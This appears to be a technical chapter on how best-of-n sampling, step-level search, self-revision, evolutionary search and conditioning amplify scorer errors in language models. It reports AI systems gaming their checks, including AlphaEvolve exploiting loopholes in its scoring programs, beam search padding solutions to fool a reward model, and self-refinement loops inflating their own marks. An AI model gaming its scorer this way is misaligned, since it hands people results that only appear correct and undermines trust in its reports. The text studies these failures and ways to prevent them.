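For the many questions whose answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-n with a perfect scorer succeeds whenever at least one draw is right. If a model is right 1 per cent of the time, 500 draws include a right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses imperfect scorers, with which best-of-n returns a right answer only if a right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

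When n, the number of sampled answers, is small, whether the top-scoring answer is right depends mostly on typical scores. Sampling two answers instead of one helps if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. When n is large, the result depends on the most extreme scores. If a group's scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). The second term keeps growing with n, so whichever group, right or wrong answers, has the wider spread eventually produces the top score, even if its average is lower.

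Let c stand for correct answers and w for wrong ones. Suppose the correct answers have the higher mean and the wrong answers have the wider spread. The two highest scores are level when

μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n)

and solving for n gives the turnover point

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.3, n* = exp(1/0.18), or about 259. n* is very sensitive to the difference in spread. A difference of 0.4 gives about 23, and 0.2 gives about 270,000.

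Yano and colleagues point out that n* is roughly where the wrong answers catch up, which need not be where accuracy peaks. The two agreed well in their simulations, but they can be far apart. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. The right ones have scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the wrong ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. The turnover point is again 259. Calculating the accuracy numerically gives these approximate figures:

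| Number of draws | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 10 to 20 | 71% |
| 259 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 43% |

Accuracy peaks long before n*. Stopping at n* gives accuracy 7 points below the peak and uses more than ten times as many samples as necessary. Even so, best-of-259 is much more accurate than a single answer.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 existing answers for each. The problems came from mathematics, formal proof and programming, and six reward models scored the answers. In 71 per cent of pairs, the right answers had a higher average score but the wrong answers' scores varied more, which is the condition for an eventual decline.

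Even so, overall accuracy was still rising at the largest n tested. With the small reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 32.6 per cent at n = 32 to 37.3 per cent at n = 8,192. On the subset of problems where selection backfired, accuracy fell from 15.8 per cent to 3.7 per cent over the same range. Three other reward models gave the same pattern. So on most of the problems that meet the condition, accuracy probably starts to fall only at large n or falls only slightly, while on a minority it falls sharply, which the overall average doesn't show.

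Yano and colleagues also propose a rule for when to stop sampling. After at least 32 draws, a program fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers. Sampling stops if the other curve is wider and the estimated turnover point has passed. With the same Skywork model at n = 8,192, the rule used 28 per cent fewer samples and left overall accuracy unchanged. In the subset where selection backfired, it raised accuracy from 3.7 to 7.9 per cent. That is only half the accuracy on the same problems with 32 samples, so the rule often stops too late. It can also fail when the wrong answers have the higher average score, which happened in 11 per cent of cases.

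### Hedging

The simplest remedy is to choose n well. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging, and their program HedgeTune finds the n at which average true quality peaks. It needs one set of answers with both proxy and true scores, and the true scores could come from a more expensive judge. Once n is chosen, only proxy scores are needed.

HedgeTune can also tune a gentler method, soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 this is plain sampling, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the Reddit experiment, when the proxy misjudged only the top 5 per cent of summaries, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10 per cent higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. For proxies that made quality worse from the start, plain sampling was best.

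Hedging works only if the answers used for tuning include dangerous ones. A small random sample would usually miss the harmful plan among the 1,000, so the proxy would look perfect and the program would recommend the largest n it can.

### Pessimistic selection

A scorer with a small average error can still be badly wrong about the answers that best-of-n finds. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in bad cases, best-of-n falls short of the best achievable quality by an amount that grows with ε√n, where ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples. Suppose an answer has probability 3/n under the base model. Because the answer is so rare, the scorer can overrate it by ε√(n/3) without its root-mean-square error exceeding ε. But n draws include that answer about 95 per cent of the time. If ε is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and n is 1,000, the scorer could overrate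 the answer by as much as 0.37.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which limits how strongly it favors high scores by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of samples. The paper proves that more samples never lower quality with this method. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, describe it as weighting each answer in direct proportion to its score, whereas the weights in soft best-of-n grow exponentially with the score.

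With such weights, the harmful plan has a weight of 12 out of a total of about 5,000, so the method picks it 0.24 per cent of the time, however many samples it draws. The average true value of the chosen plan is about 6.4, which is better than the 4.9 from plain sampling but well below the 8.0 from best-of-9. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports the same trade-off in the original tests, where the method prevents the decline but struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n for most of the models and scorers.

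Yu and colleagues instead penalize individual answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small second network to predict a reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The second network predicts badly on answers unlike those it trained on, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and return the answer with the highest result.

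The table shows accuracy in per cent for a 3-billion-weight Llama model. The first figure in each cell is the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, and the second is the accuracy at n = 512. The second network was trained only on ordinary answers to school mathematics problems.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
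| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| Reasoning outside mathematics (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On BigBench-Hard, using the reward model to pick the best of 512 answers gave a correct answer less than 2 per cent of the time. On the two harder tests, the program did best when it ignored the reward model and returned the most familiar-looking answer. That is a strange result for a method meant to improve on typical answers, and it shows that the reward model's scores were of little use on those tests.

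In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, detailed and incorrect solution to a problem about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct solution from 976th to first. The long solution also ignored the required format for the final answer, so some of the gain may come from the penalty's preference for correctly formatted answers. A penalty for strangeness would also count against a correct solution that nobody had thought of before, which is sometimes what people want from a large search.

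### Choosing how cautious to be

Hsu and colleagues argue that the right amount of caution depends on the question. Their program looks at how the proxy scores bunch near the maximum. If many answers have nearly the top score, small errors decide which one wins, so the program uses the cautious proportional weights. If high scores are rare, it uses something closer to the exponential weights, because a cautious method would seldom pick the few good answers. (Hsu and colleagues call the first case a heavy tail, although the term usually refers to rare, very large values.)

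Hsu and colleagues compared Best-of-Tails with best-of-n, soft best-of-n and InferenceTimePessimism on mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, with n from 1 to 1,024. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved and then declined, while InferenceTimePessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails avoided the decline and reached higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of bunching is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and that a distribution with several peaks can distort it. The method also uses only the proxy's scores, which could be the same whether the proxy correctly identified one excellent answer or badly overrated a terrible one.

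### A defence of plain best-of-n

Block, who worked on both of the pessimistic methods, has also argued that plain best-of-n is better than this research suggests. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) object to measuring quality as an average score. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between two answers, so nobody observes a numerical true score, and it may not be meaningful to say that one exists. They instead use the win rate, the probability that the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the base model, with ties counting as half a win.

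They prove that if the scorer rarely misjudges which of two ordinary answers is better, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate with no more samples than necessary. They also show that the method from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* can be arbitrarily worse by this measure. This helps explain why practitioners keep using best-of-n and why more complicated methods have had trouble beating it.

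But a win rate counts a narrow loss the same as a disaster. For the 1,000 plans, the win rate is 89 per cent at n = 9 and 90 per cent at n = 100, although the average true value falls from 8.0 to −0.6. The win rate peaks at 94 per cent at n = 31, where the method picks the harmful plan about 3 per cent of the time, more than three times as often as at n = 9. Win rate is a sensible measure for choosing between two chatbot replies when the worst reply is merely unhelpful, but much less so when one option would delete the backups.

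Sriraman and Block accept that best-of-n gets worse when n is too large, even by their measure, and propose a variant that provably doesn't. It adds a penalty based on how much the probability a method gives to outcomes exceeds M times the base model's. This is a softer form of an amplification cap, and unlike best-of-n's cap of n, it doesn't loosen as people draw more samples. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the base model's outputs, sets such a limit in advance.

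## Choosing among reasoning steps and revising answers

Keeping the best of n finished answers can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. Many systems select earlier, while the model is still working through a problem, and others have the model rewrite its answer after criticism. The optimization pressure these methods put on the predictor ranges from none to an enormous amount, though people call all of them reasoning.

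### Writing out the steps

If s stands for a possible chain of thought, the probability that a model reaches answer a is

p(a) = Σₛ p(s) × p(a | s)

Suppose a model finds a sound approach to a problem 70 per cent of the time. If it answers correctly 90 per cent of the time after a sound approach and 10 per cent of the time after an unsound one, it is right 66 per cent of the time overall. That may be far more often than if it had to answer at once. But this is still plain sampling, because nothing compares or discards chains of reasoning, so the amplification cap is 1 relative to the same model given the same prompt. The same is true of a model that writes out a whole search as text, like the one trained on Countdown records.

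A model trained with reinforcement learning can still carry the effects of that earlier selection when a program draws only one chain.

### Why selecting at every step is stronger

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps. Best-of-4 on whole answers writes four solutions, or 80 steps, and keeps one. A program could instead draw four candidates for each step in turn, keeping the one with the highest proxy score before moving to the next step. The model still writes 80 steps, but the program selects 20 times instead of once, and the caps from those selections multiply.

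| Procedure | Steps written | Amplification cap | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Best of 4 whole answers | 80 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Best of 4 at each step | 80 | 4²⁰, or about 10¹² | 12.7 |

The KL figures come from the formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.636 for n = 4. The logarithm of a whole answer's amplification is the sum of the logarithms for its steps, so 20 selections give 20 × 0.636 = 12.7. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, that the KL divergence is at most the single-selection formula times the average number of selections. Selecting among whole answers would need about 900,000 samples to reach 12.7 nats.

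The calculation assumes that every answer has exactly 20 steps, that the four candidates are independent draws from the unmodified model given the steps kept so far, and that only the winner continues. Under these assumptions, the cap holds for any scorer. The KL figure is an upper bound, and it is nearly exact when each possible step is so improbable that the same one rarely comes up twice. Beirami and colleagues point out that earlier papers treated the formula as exact. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the program draws.

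A real search usually falls well short of the cap, but it can still be very powerful. Suppose each of the 20 steps is a choice between two equally likely options, one of which the scorer always scores higher. The base model picks the higher-scoring option at all 20 steps about once in a million tries. Best-of-4 on whole answers raises this to about four in a million. Best-of-4 at each step raises it to 27.5 per cent, because the higher-scoring option is among the four candidates 15 times out of 16.

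The scorer's errors also add up over steps. Suppose all steps are equally good, each step's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and an answer's score is the sum over its 20 steps. Picking the best of 4 whole answers gives one overrated by 4.6 on average, while picking the best of 4 candidates at each step gives one overrated by 20.6. The base model would produce an answer that overrated about once in half a million samples.

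Some published systems go further than the 20-step example. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports bounds for a method that builds a reply by choosing each block of text from several candidates. The KL divergence was at most 2.9 nats with two candidates per block and at most 27.7 with sixteen. The reward, measured as the worst result across several objectives, rose only from 0.68 to 1.27. A program that selected among whole replies would need about 3 trillion of them to reach 27.7 nats.

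Step selection is limited by its need for a scorer that can judge unfinished work. Suppose each of the 1,000 plans consists of three choices among ten options. If the scorer overrates the harmful plan's choices from the start, taking the best of 4 at each step leads to that plan 4.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for best-of-4 on whole plans. If the scorer instead rates each partial plan by the average proxy score of the plans it could become, the harmful plan's mistaken score of 12 barely affects the first choice, because it is averaged with the scores of 99 ordinary plans that share the same opening. By a rough calculation, the search then ends at the harmful plan a little under 1 per cent of the time. Step selection is therefore more likely to reach a harmful plan when the scorer overrates a whole line of work than when the error is confined to one final score.

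### Searching over several lines of reasoning

A program that keeps only one candidate per step will discard any good solution that looks unpromising at first. Beam search, the method used in the translation programs, reduces this risk by keeping several partial solutions. In reasoning, it extends each one by a step instead of a word, and usually scores them with a process reward model, which is trained to judge each step of a solution instead of only the result.

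Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained one without human labels. From each step of a solution, they had the base model write many continuations and recorded how often these reached the right answer. The scorer learned to predict that rate. With 16 candidates and a beam width of 4, their search works like this:

1. The model writes 16 possible first steps.
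2. The scorer rates each of them.
3. The program keeps the best four.
4. The model writes four possible next steps after each of the four, which makes 16 candidates again.
5. The program repeats the scoring, pruning and writing until the solutions end, for at most 40 rounds.
6. The program adds up the scores of all finished solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

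The cap is about the same as before. The expected number of times a given solution's first step appears is at most 16 times its probability, and each later step raises that multiple by a factor of at most 4, so the cap for a 20-step solution is 16 × 4¹⁹, or about 4 × 10¹². The numbers in this section are typical. The search in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) drew four candidates per beam for up to 20 steps, and it sampled them at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the model's distribution before any scoring.

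Some searches include a brake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that ranks each partial solution by

Σ log p(step) + λ × score

where the sum runs over the steps so far. A step that the model gives a probability of one in a million costs 13.8 nats, so with λ = 1 it survives against a near-certain alternative only if it raises the score by 13.8 or more. A large λ removes the brake. With λ close to zero, the program looks for the most probable text, which can be a bad text too, as the empty translations showed.

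Search can greatly improve a model's accuracy. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion weights, using a well-chosen search method, beat one with 405 billion on the MATH-500 problems. The best search method depended heavily on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem.

### When search exploits the scorer

Snell and colleagues tested their search on 500 competition problems with one of Google's PaLM 2 models. With a small budget, beam search clearly beat best-of-n. With larger budgets, up to 256 answers, its advantage shrank, and it often did worse than best-of-n.

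The overall figures average over opposite trends at different difficulty levels. The researchers sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them unaided. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-n didn't. On the next two groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n. On the hardest group, no method helped much. Their explanation is that a scorer is mostly right about easy problems, so further optimization mainly amplifies whatever irrelevant features it has learned to reward. They add that the base model rarely solves harder problems, so even a flawed scorer is useful there.

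The search added repetitive steps with little content to the end of some solutions and cut others down to one or two steps. The scorer presumably rated both kinds highly. An earlier scorer, trained on a public set of human labels, was so easy to exploit that even best-of-n exploited it. Snell and colleagues suspect this was because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4, whose writing differed from their model's.

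Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, which extends each candidate by a few more steps at a temperature of 0 and scores where it ends up. This should give better estimates, but it generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. They think lookahead exploits flaws in the scorer, since they regard it as the strongest optimizer of the three. But they also mention another likely cause, which is that lookahead uses two to four times as much text per candidate, so the result is weak evidence of exploitation.

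Later methods try to make search less greedy. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) treats the task as sampling with backtracking, and warns that tree searches built purely to maximize reward may lose the base model's diversity. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes several methods that vote on the final answers of many partial solutions instead of returning the top-scoring one. A vote after beam search is weaker than it looks, because the surviving solutions often descend from the same few early steps and may all share the mistake if the scorer picked a bad opening.

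### Revising an answer after feedback

A model can also improve one answer repeatedly. The program puts the answer back into the prompt with a list of its faults and a request for a better version. The list might come from the model itself, from a second model, or, if the answer is code, from running it.

An amplification cap offers no protection when a model revises its answer using feedback. Each revision is a plain sample from the model, but the feedback has changed the text the model is continuing. If the feedback gave the harmful plan a score of 12 and the other 999 plans scores of 10 or less, a capable model would probably choose the harmful plan on its next try. The feedback would have the same effect as selection, even though no program drew several answers and discarded some.

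Revision can also make answers worse. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise by showing it up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Its average accuracy kept rising well past four rounds of revision, but about 38 per cent of correct answers became incorrect on the next revision. As with the racing kart, the training data had no examples of a situation the model would face, in this case a correct answer that needed no change. A reviser that breaks 38 per cent of its right answers and fixes 20 per cent of its wrong ones in each round would settle at about 34 per cent correct. Snell and colleagues therefore used a vote or a scorer to pick one answer from the whole sequence.

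Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied a task with no right answer to check against in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. A model edited each of 23 human-written college application essays five times. The same model, given a different prompt, judged the essays, providing criticism and scores out of 10. Human readers with a background in the humanities then scored the essays by the same criteria, without knowing which round of editing each came from.

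With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks climbed far above the human marks, which fell in the last round. People agreed that the grammar kept improving, but not that the depth, detail or style did. Pan and colleagues then gave the essays to another copy of the judge that hadn't seen the conversation, and its marks stayed close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 was therefore a reasonable judge of a single essay, and the inflation came from the repeated exchange.

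The gap was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and larger with three shared rounds than with one. It was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues think a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. A judge who reads a record of repeated revisions might instead predict rising marks because marks usually rise in such records. But then the inflation should have continued when the judge saw more rounds than the author, and it apparently didn't, though with 23 essays a smaller gap could have gone unnoticed.

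GPT-4's marks were also inflated, but its essays were still improving by human standards in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) claims more broadly that learning from rewards in context can lead even honest models to exploit them.

### Evolving programs

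Evolutionary search combines selection with revision. A language model proposes changes to a program, a fixed piece of software scores each new version, and the next round starts from the best versions. One early system, FunSearch, wrote short programs that built mathematical objects, and *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits it with some of the first results by language models on open problems.

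In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied its successor, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. In eleven dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touched a central one, beating the previous record of 592.

For most problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that were search methods. Each program had a time limit, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and it was scored on the best object it found, so one call to the language model could start a search through millions of candidates.

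This almost removes the base model's influence on the output. The caps multiply over generations, as they do over reasoning steps. More importantly, ordinary optimization code produces the final object, and that code has no tendency to stay close to what a person would write. If the score has a flaw, this kind of search is very likely to find it.

### When the checker had a gap

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Their first problem asked for a function that maximizes a certain ratio of integrals. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimates to get impossibly high scores. The team says that next time it would allow only step functions with a fixed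 step size, which had worked on similar problems.

Another problem had a subtler flaw. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges, and a triangle is three points that are all joined to each other. The task was to find the smallest possible share of triangles for every share of edges. AlphaEvolve submitted 100 graphs, and the scorer plotted each graph as a single point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and rewarded a small area under the lines.

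AlphaEvolve's graphs were all valid, but the straight lines between them passed through values that no graph can reach. A graph with half of all possible edges can have no triangles, and one with two thirds of them must have at least 22.2 per cent of all possible triangles. The line between these points gives 13.3 per cent when 60 per cent of the edges are present, but the true minimum there is 14.2 per cent. AlphaEvolve placed its graphs so that the lines cut off as much area as possible below the true minimum, and its score beat the proven optimum.

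The researchers fixed this with two facts about the true curve. It never falls as edges are added, and it never rises more than three times as fast as the share of edges. They replaced the straight lines with a flat line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and used the lowest line at each place as the estimate. In the example this gives 22.2 per cent at the 60 per cent mark. That is too high, but the method never gives an estimate that is too low. The estimate gets closer to the true curve as more graphs are added, and with this method AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

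For other problems, the team built in protection from the start. In one, the goal was to place infinitely long cylinders so that each touched all the others. Solutions with nearly parallel cylinders could exploit rounding errors, so the scorer required every contact to lie inside a box with side length 100. In a problem about distances between the corners of a polygon, the scorer divided the error by the square of the shortest side so that crowding the corners together would not improve the score. For a third problem, the researchers compared two scorers, a fast one that used rounded decimals and could be exploited, and a slower one that used exact fractions.

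A suspicious score doesn't always mean that the search cheated. Georgiev and colleagues once asked AlphaEvolve to confirm the boundary of a region they thought they had worked out, and it couldn't. Its examples led them to a condition they had overlooked, and another mathematician later proved the inequalities they conjectured as a result. In another case the score was correct but misleading. AlphaEvolve found sets of numbers that slightly beat a known growth rate, but the team concluded that the advantage came from the sets' modest size and would vanish for larger ones.

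Both cheats were easy to notice because a known theorem limited how good a score could be. On an open problem, the same flaw could have been mistaken for a new record. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) warns mathematicians that AlphaEvolve optimizes whatever the scoring program measures. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) therefore makes the mathematician responsible for designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

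A great advantage of mathematics is that the final result can often be checked separately and exactly. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) converts the winning solution to exact fractions, replaces each logarithm with a bound rounded in the safe direction, and recalculates everything. A cheat that survives the search would fail this check, though it would waste some computing.

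An essay or a business plan has no such check, only a slower but better reviewer. The reviewer remains useful as long as the search doesn't optimize against their judgment. If a team reruns the search after each rejection until a plan passes, the search can exploit the reviewer's errors as it would any other scorer's.

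## Asking a predictor for improbable, better-than-human output

A user can also try to get an exceptional answer without a search or a scorer by telling the predictor that the answer is exceptional. For example, the prompt might introduce a prizewinning essay or a proof that settled a famous problem, which the model then writes. This is called conditioning: asking a predictor what follows if a stated fact is true. A text can be outstanding because its author was skilled or lucky, or because no human wrote it, and a good predictor gives weight to each explanation.

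### What a condition does to the odds

Let p(x) be the probability that the base model gives to an outcome x, and let δ be the probability of the stated fact E. Bayes' rule gives

p(x | E) = p(x) × p(E | x) / δ

Conditioning on an event E of probability δ makes any outcome x at most 1/δ times as likely, since p(E | x) is at most 1. If x alone determines whether E holds, every outcome that satisfies E becomes exactly 1/δ times as likely, and the KL divergence of the conditioned distribution from the original is log(1/δ).

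Suppose a model has learned the proxy scores of the 1,000 plans, and the scores of the 999 harmless ones are spread evenly between 0 and 10. If asked for a plan that scored at least 9, it chooses among about 101 plans and picks the harmful one about 1 per cent of the time, ten times as often as in plain sampling. If asked for a plan that scored more than 10, it picks the harmful plan every time, exactly as the maximizer does, and the cap is then 1,000.

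So asking for an improbable success is a kind of selection. A program could get the same result by drawing answers from the base model until one met the condition, which would take 1/δ draws on average. A prompt takes one draw however small δ is, whereas best-of-n needs more samples to select more strongly.

A small δ becomes dangerous when the condition favours outcomes for being extreme. A question about the capital of Peru may have a tiny probability as an exact string, but it is harmless because it mostly makes text about Peru more likely.

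### Learning only from successes

Developers can build a condition into a model by keeping only the records that ended well and training the model to imitate them. Russo (2026) analyses this practice, known as success conditioning, in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. For a single decision, let π(a) be how often the demonstrators choose action a, Q(a) the action's chance of success and V their overall success rate. The trained model chooses a with probability

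π(a) × Q(a) / V

and its success rate is V + Var(Q)/V, where Var(Q) is the variance of the chance of success across the demonstrators' choices. A variance is never negative, so the success rate can't fall. Russo proves that this also holds for long sequences of decisions.

The improvement can be tiny. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5 per cent of the time and another 50.5 per cent, and the demonstrators choose each equally often. Imitating their successes raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, which is 1 per cent of the possible gain.

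Russo also proves that success conditioning exactly maximizes improvement, as measured by a standard approximation, while keeping the model within a certain χ² divergence of the demonstrators. This measure squares the change in each probability and divides by the original probability, so it heavily penalizes making rare actions common. Raising an outcome's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence but about 100 to the χ² divergence.

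Success conditioning is not always cautious, because its limit on χ² depends on the data. The limit equals Var(Q)/V², so it is loose when a few rare actions account for most of the successes. If only the harmful plan counts as a success, the limit is 999, which is just enough for that plan to have all the probability.

Repeating success conditioning removes the caution that remains after one round. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. In the example with two nearly equal options, the model needs 230 rounds to choose the better one 99 per cent of the time. If each plan counts as a success with probability equal to its proxy score divided by 12, the model picks the harmful plan 0.24 per cent of the time after one round, 6 per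 cent after ten, 45 per cent after twenty and 88 per cent after thirty. Restricting the model to actions the starting policy sometimes takes gives little protection, because language models give nearly every token some probability.

### Skill and luck

Success conditioning can't lower the success rate, but it can lower the average payoff if success is defined as an outcome that takes luck. Suppose 90 per cent of demonstrators take a sure payment of 5, while the other 10 per cent take a gamble that pays 10 one time in 100 and otherwise nothing. Only gamblers receive 10, so a model asked to act like someone who received 10 always gambles. It earns 0.1 on average, compared with 4.51 for the demonstrators.

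Here δ is 0.001, so the cap is 1,000. A record of a winning gamble reaches that cap, becoming 1,000 times as likely in the model's predictions. Choosing to gamble accounts for a factor of 10 and winning for a factor of 100. When the model acts in the world, it controls only whether to gamble, so it still wins one gamble in 100.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) made this kind of request a general method. They trained a transformer on records of play that listed, at each step, the total reward still to come, the situation and the action. The model learned only to predict the action. To use it, they set a high target for total reward, let the model act and subtracted each reward from the target as the model earned it.

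In one task, an agent had to pick up a key in one room and use it at a door two rooms later. Random moves succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. After training on 10,000 records of random moves, a plain imitator succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time and Decision Transformer 94.6 per cent. In the video game Seaquest, Decision Transformer reached higher scores than any in its training data.

Chen and colleagues suggest that Decision Transformer needed no special caution because it has no value estimate to maximize. Other methods estimate the value of each action and then choose the action with the highest estimate, which favors actions whose value they have overestimated. But the games Chen and colleagues used involve little chance, so a sequence of moves that won once will probably win again.

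In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested the method on tasks that involve chance. In their gambling task, one action always earns 1, while another earns 1 half the time but has an average reward of -2.5. A model asked for a reward of 1 takes the losing gamble a third of the time, however much data it is trained on. They also used the number puzzle 2048 and Connect Four against an opponent who plays partly at random. The table gives each method's best average score, where 1 is the highest possible.

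| Task | Asking for a high return | Maximizing a cautious value estimate (CQL) | Paster and colleagues' method (ESPER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER sorts the records into groups, and its training penalizes any grouping that helps to predict the environment's random moves. It then labels each record with its group's average return, and the user asks for a high label. In the example of the sure payment and the gamble, the groups would be the people who took each option, with labels of 5 and 0.1, so a model asked for the highest label would take the sure payment. Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a record met the goal gives no further information about the environment's random moves.

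Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved a limit on how far a model can fall short of the return it is asked for:

shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The share of records that reach the requested return is α, and ε is the largest chance, at any step, that the environment departs from its usual response. For the gamble, ε is 0.01 and α is 0.001, so the limit on the shortfall is about 10. With rewards on this scale the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway, so the limit guarantees nothing. If the environment is deterministic, ε is 0 and the model can match the best policy, provided some records reach the best return.

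Such records can be very scarce, even in tasks that don't involve chance. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, a good move on the better route earns 1 point, but demonstrators make it only one time in ten. On the worse route, a good move earns half a point and they make it half the time. A model asked for 5 points nearly always takes the worse route, because demonstrators reach 5 points on it about 98 times as often. Only a total higher than the worse route can earn would single out the better one, and in a 20-step task the demonstrators reach such a total less than once in ten billion tries.

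Moderately ambitious requests can still get better results than cautious ones. Russo imagines 99 volatile options, whose payoffs average 0.5 but mostly fall near 0 or 1, and one reliable option that pays about 0.9. The reliable option pays more than 0.8 about 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for a typical volatile one, so a request for at least 0.8 strongly favours the reliable option. But the reliable option pays more than 0.99 only 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 6.4 per cent for a typical volatile one, so a request for more than 0.99 leads the model to choose a volatile option.

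Writing text involves no luck of this kind, since the model just appends each token to the previous ones, but luck matters when success depends on the world outside the text. If someone asks for the trading strategy of a fund that grew tenfold in a year, the most likely answer involves heavy borrowing. Lucky winners are already overrepresented in the training text, and the request selects for them further.

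### Claims of quality and naming an expert

A user can condition a language model on text that says an answer is good, but not on the answer being good. *Conditioning Predictive Models* shows this with a version of GPT-3.5 and the AI alignment problem, which far more texts claim to solve than actually solve. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When the title also presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model announced a full solution and outlined what the report would cover.

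Suppose one text in 100,000 is a masterpiece, and the word "masterpiece" introduces half of all masterpieces and one in 1,000 other texts. A text introduced by the word is then about 500 times as likely to be a masterpiece as a text chosen at random, but 99.5 per cent of the texts it introduces are still ordinary ones with an exaggerated label.

Tests of prompts that name an expert are consistent with this. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried prompts such as "You are an expert in math" on nine open models and 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the prompt helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B improved most often, on 37 per cent of tasks, when the prompt named an expert in a fairly specific field. Very narrow expert roles made Gemma-2-27B worse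 on 22 per cent of tasks, twice as many as they improved. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer drawback. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy was 71.6 per cent without a persona, 68.0 with a very short expert description and 66.3 with a long one. On open-ended questions that another model marked out of 10, the expert descriptions raised marks in five of eight categories, by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science, but marks for coding fell by 0.65. In one example, a model asked for the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but got it wrong when told it was a mathematician.

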